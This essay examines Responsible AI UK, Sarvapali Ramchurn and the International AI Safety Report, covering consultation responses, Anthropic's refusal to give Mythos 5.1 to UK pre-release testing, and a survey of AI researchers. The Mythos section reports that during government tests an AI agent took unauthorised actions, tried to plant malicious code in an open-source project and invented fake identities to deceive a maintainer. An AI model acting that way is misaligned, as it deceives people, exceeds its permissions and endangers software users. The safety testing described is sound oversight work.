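The interim edition ends with two criticisms from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish member of the Expert Advisory Panel. He thought the tone was too negative. Bengio and the other contributors had written that the future of AI was not predetermined, but Seoighe worried that policymakers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and that this would weaken the report's influence.

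He also thought the report's scope was too narrow. He wanted future editions to examine AI's effects on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and to discuss regulation alongside technical solutions. He called it a significant omission that the report lacked attention to human rights assessments before AI systems are developed and deployed.

Later editions address some of this. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* states that AI is helpful in most applications and puts more emphasis on the choices people can make about it. The 2026 edition covers companies' risk management, emerging legal requirements and ways for society to withstand AI-related harm. Its sections on manipulation and human autonomy cover part of what Seoighe asked for.

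The 2026 edition, though, dropped its sections on bias and privacy. Bengio and colleagues argued that a synthesis is most useful where scientific understanding is weakest. That choice is reasonable, but it leaves officials with more to do. Someone deciding whether a hospital should use an AI system would find evidence in the report about false medical advice and overreliance on AI, but would have to look elsewhere for a full account of discrimination, patient privacy and the system's benefits.

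## What have Ramchurn and Responsible AI UK said about the report and AI safety?

Responsible AI UK (RAi UK) has publicised the International AI Safety Report without saying much about its findings. Most policy statements that carry Ramchurn's name are joint ones on subjects such as human rights and regulation. In September 2026, however, he contributed to a post about a dispute close to the report's concerns. Anthropic, a leading American AI company, had declined to let the British government test its newest model before release.

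### Comments on the report

RAi UK's *Reports* page lists the January 2025 edition alongside the network's own publications and calls the collaboration behind it unprecedented. RAi UK's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) says the collaboration aims to create an internationally shared scientific understanding of advanced AI's risks and ways to reduce them. Both passages describe the report without assessing it, so they don't show whether RAi UK thinks, for example, that loss of control is likely enough to prepare for now.

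The annual report also lists the safety report among responses to policy consultations, in the same list that contains the statement about "AI Sustainability". This is slightly misleading, because Bengio's team was not answering a consultation and RAi UK did not write the safety report.

Ramchurn's foreword to the annual report does not mention the safety report, and he did not comment in the government's May 2024 press release. RAi UK's descriptions are the organisation's own and shouldn't be read as his opinion of the findings.

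### Ramchurn on present and future risks

In the foreword, Ramchurn wrote that RAi UK had changed its strategy to "focus on greater present impacts while anticipating future threats and challenges". His examples of progress included planned trials of AI in health and care trusts, teaching people of different ages about AI, and reducing bias in systems and data. He also announced that RAi UK's next annual meeting would be about deploying AI responsibly in critical national infrastructure.

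Ramchurn had been blunter in slides from May 2025, where he wrote that short- and medium-term risks "remain outstanding" while the government stresses longer-term safety.

That complaint is about priorities and is compatible with taking the longer-term risks seriously. The 2026 edition of the safety report nevertheless moved away from his emphasis by leaving bias, privacy and the environment to other assessments. Someone could accept that choice and still think, as Ramchurn apparently did, that the government was neglecting the harms AI already causes.

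### Joint submissions

Ramchurn is also a co-author of several responses to official consultations. Each has between three and fourteen authors, and the author lists don't indicate who wrote what, so the responses show positions he was willing to put his name to.

The earliest of them to deal with international governance is Ramchurn's 2024 response, written with Sarah Kiden and Sebastian Stein of Southampton, to the UN's interim report *Governing AI for Humanity*. RAi UK's one-sentence summary mentions a call for closer alignment between international norms and how AI is developed and rolled out, but leaves unclear whether the response or the UN report makes that call. It is probably the UN report.

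In 2025 Ramchurn, Kiden, Yazdanpanah and five others wrote evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, submitted for RAi UK and a Southampton project on "citizen-centric" AI. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI Written Evidence* recommended that discussions about regulation begin while people are still conceiving and designing a system, because intervention is likely to work best then. A hospital that decides at that stage whether software may rank patients for treatment has more choices than one that discovers the ranking after buying the product. On 29 October 2025, Kiden gave oral evidence based on the submission.

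This is similar to Ciarán Seoighe's complaint that the interim edition neglected human rights assessments done before AI systems are developed. The safety report mostly starts later, with what a trained model can do. Starting earlier makes good sense for a system built for one purpose, but it is harder for a general-purpose model, whose developers may not know at the design stage what it will be able to do or who will use it.

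Another joint response from 2025, by Ramchurn and 13 co-authors, went to a UN study of AI, cultural rights and development. It drew on workshops with 59 people from diverse backgrounds in 19 countries, who helped devise a way to evaluate how image generators represent cultures. Like government testers, these researchers need to find out what a model will produce across a huge range of requests. The government's testers check whether it will help with an attack, while the workshops were about whether it portrays people properly.

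RAi UK addressed global inequality again in a July 2025 white paper, written with partners in India, Indonesia, Africa and South America. According to the RAi UK annual report, RAi UK and its partners criticise the direct transfer of AI governance from rich countries to poorer ones. They argue that the concentration of AI development worsens existing inequalities and that the resulting rules don't address what poorer countries need.

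The most recent joint response, from 2026, concerns the AI Growth Lab, a British government proposal for a "regulatory sandbox" covering the whole economy. In a sandbox, companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some of the usual rules relaxed. RAi UK invited the leaders of all its funded projects to contribute, and Ramchurn and eight others combined the replies. They welcomed the idea, saying that a well-designed sandbox can remove regulatory barriers and help regulators learn. They recommended ways to design it so that all of society benefits and the risks stay under control.

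A sandbox can ease the safety report's "evidence dilemma" because it produces evidence before a product is widely used. It suits harms that are visible and limited, such as a tool giving some customers bad financial advice. It would help less with loss of control, where the safety report warned that serious harm might come soon after the first clear evidence.

### The dispute over Mythos 5.1

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which hosts the safety report's secretariat, had tested Anthropic's models before. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, AISI found in April 2026 that the preview version of Mythos was the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts.

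eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in a later round of tests, researchers recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. One AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented fake identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so the tests did not reflect ordinary commercial use. Anthropic acknowledged that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed, and paused some external cyber evaluations.

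Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, only to approved partners on 1 September 2026. On 9 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit it to AISI. TNW, citing the Financial Times, added that comparable American organisations had received access, that British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American AI companies, and that Anthropic had not publicly explained its decision.

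RAi UK responded on 11 September with a post titled *Anthropic's AISI refusal heralds the end of the road*, shortened here from a title that refers to "mutual collaboration" on assessing frontier AI. The byline lists Aled Lloyd Owen as lead author, "with contributions from" Ramchurn, Gina Neff and Wendy Hall, but doesn't specify what each contributed. Still, the post takes a much stronger public position on testing advanced AI than anything in the consultation responses, and Ramchurn allowed his name to appear on it.

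RAi UK launched an International Ambassadors Council in October 2025, and Hall co-chaired its first meeting. According to RAi UK's annual report, the themes that emerged included creating a network to link institutions around the world with AI safety institutes and making joint testing a priority.

Anthropic's refusal mattered because AISI could do nothing about it. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill. Companies do benefit from sharing, since AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. But a company can withdraw whenever it decides the benefit is too small or the political downsides are too great.

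The failed tests may have influenced Anthropic, but they are probably not the whole explanation, because the company gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations and OpenAI soon became involved too. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would not get access to new models from either company. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

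Pressure from Washington fits these facts better, though it isn't proven to be why Anthropic refused. The Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Anthropic also had a particular reason to avoid a quarrel. Earlier in 2026 the US government had imposed export controls on its Fable and Mythos models, and the company offered Washington more early access to resolve the matter, according to a summary published with Kelly's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

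### Was it the end of the road?

The post's prediction looked right for about a month. Then, on 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. The reversal did not, however, oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to share anything.

AISI also continued to study the earlier models. Its *Blog* lists a 23 October article on why Mythos 5 attempted the attack on the open-source project.

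The post has held up better as a warning about voluntary testing. A foreign government's request appears to have been enough to interrupt AISI's access, and another could do so again. Five weeks after the reported reversal, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still thought AISI's way of working had been under threat. A law could require companies to submit models for testing, but Britain might struggle to enforce that law against an American company that chose not to release its model there.

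The episode also illustrates the safety report's point that companies know far more about their models than regulators do. A precaution tied to a test result protects the public only if someone trustworthy runs the test. eWeek reported that, in Anthropic's own assessment, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulation runs, down from roughly 80% for an earlier Mythos model. AISI had no chance to check the figure before the release. On 9 October Trump's AI task force said that developers must report security incidents, but those reports come only after an incident has happened.

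RAi UK and the International AI Safety Report both raise concerns about the imbalance of information, and they differ mostly in role. The report only describes the imbalance, while RAi UK is free to criticise a company by name.

### A survey of AI researchers

RAi UK has also publicised research that plays down the most extreme risks. In December 2025 it published a post by Ananya Karanam of University College London, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, subtitled "Our survey suggests not". The survey is by Karanam and her colleagues at the university. Ramchurn is not an author of the post or the paper behind it, and neither states his views.

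The full paper is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), by O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues. They collected 43,325 AI papers that researchers had posted to an online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed a survey to 99,516 of the authors, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Just over three quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, 81% were men, and a quarter worked in the United States.

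The central question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" People could write whatever they liked, and 3,718 did. The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. Some of the results were:

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
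| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Energy and resources | 1.4% |
| Environment | 1.3% |

The researchers surveyed were optimistic overall, with 87% saying that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an official 2023 survey. The two groups were closer on harms, and both most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime from a list. Two thirds of the researchers thought that developers should be accountable for what their systems do in the world.

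O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that policymakers and researchers should work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". The 3% figure for existential risk is weak support for this, because researchers could name only their single greatest worry. One who thought extinction quite possible but job losses more pressing would count only under jobs. An earlier survey of 2,778 researchers had asked directly for the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. O'Donovan and colleagues fairly object that such questions treat researchers as forecasters and hide their uncertainty, but their own question does not measure how likely or how serious researchers consider any risk to be.

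The ranking also depends on how the team defined the categories. "Alignment and control" is closer than "existential risk" to what the safety report calls loss of control, which need not be catastrophic. Together the two categories could make up as much as 7.4% of answers, which would rank fourth, just ahead of jobs. Karanam acknowledges in her post that the 3% figure understates how many people worried about control or alignment. But other concerns can be combined too, and nearly a quarter of answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

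The survey also has more ordinary limits. The team gives a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey, and the responses they analysed come to only 4.3% of the people they emailed. The survey was in English, and people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer. It is also old for the field. Respondents answered before OpenAI released o1, and well before an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into a real project during a government test.

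The survey conflicts with the safety report less than Karanam's title implies. The report covers malicious use, false information and jobs, and until 2026 it also covered bias, which concerned the researchers. Ramchurn's reported specialism would rank near the bottom of the survey, since energy and the environment together were the main worry in at most 2.7% of answers, but a low ranking is a poor reason for an adviser to ignore them.
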